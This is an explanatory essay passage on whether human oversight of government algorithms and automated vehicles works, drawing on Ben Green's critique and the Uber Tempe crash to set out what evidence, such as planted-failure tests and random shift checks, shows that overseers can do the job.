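In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He also argued that the policies can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable by creating the impression that somebody is in control.

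Suppose a welfare office uses software that wrongly accuses many people of fraud. If an official has to approve each accusation, the office can defend the software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. But an official with 200 cases a day will approve most of them, so the approval step does little to protect the people accused, and the official may take the blame for the mistakes.

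The evidence supports much of the first objection. Most of Anthropic's paid testers, for example, approved a planted dangerous command. But people tend to oversee better when they know the task well or know what errors to look for. So one reply to Green is that oversight can work if the law requires overseers to have competence, authority and enough time, and organisations to test whether their overseers succeed.

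Testing is the most important of these. Vasquez was trained and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She could take control instantly by steering or braking, and an attentive person would probably have had time to do so. Uber could therefore have claimed that she had the competence, authority and time to intervene, but it rarely checked whether its operators kept watching the road on an ordinary shift.

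Green's proposal is close to this reply. He would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm. The disagreement is mainly about what to assume without such evidence. Green's position is safer because wrongly assuming that oversight works harms the people affected by the algorithm.

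### What evidence would show that an overseer can do the job?

An organisation needs evidence from conditions close to its overseers' everyday work to show that they can do the job, because a training certificate shows only that they once passed a test.

| Question | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Do overseers notice failures? | The share of realistic planted failures they catch, and how often they intervene needlessly |
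| Do they have enough time? | How long the slowest overseers take to notice, understand and act, compared with the time the machine leaves them |
| Does their attention last? | Results from the end of a shift as well as the beginning |
| Are they free to intervene? | Records of people stopping the machine, and of how managers treated them afterwards |
| Do they add protection? | The failures that get through with an overseer and without one |

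A handful of successful tests isn't enough to show that overseers rarely miss failures. If they miss a share m of failures, the chance that they catch all n planted failures is (1 − m)ⁿ, assuming that the tests are independent. To be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1%, an organisation needs about 300 tests without a miss, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe, so little more than one test each would have been enough to judge the group. Finding out whether a particular operator was much worse than the rest would have taken many more tests.

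A company can use a simulator or a closed track to test safely how operators respond to a pedestrian. But people pay more attention when they know they are being tested, so the company also needs to check how operators behave on ordinary shifts. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. That number doesn't show how common the problem was, because supervisors usually checked the video only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Checking video from a random sample of shifts would have given a fair estimate.

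The organisation should also name a person who understands these results and has the authority to take the machine out of use if the results are poor. This would help meet the tracing condition and make it harder to leave all the responsibility with the overseer.

The tests need repeating whenever the machine or the job changes. When Uber removed the second operator, it could have measured whether one person noticed hazards as reliably as two. If one person was less reliable, it could have kept the second operator, shortened the time each person spent at the wheel or found a way to leave Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber made all three changes after the crash.
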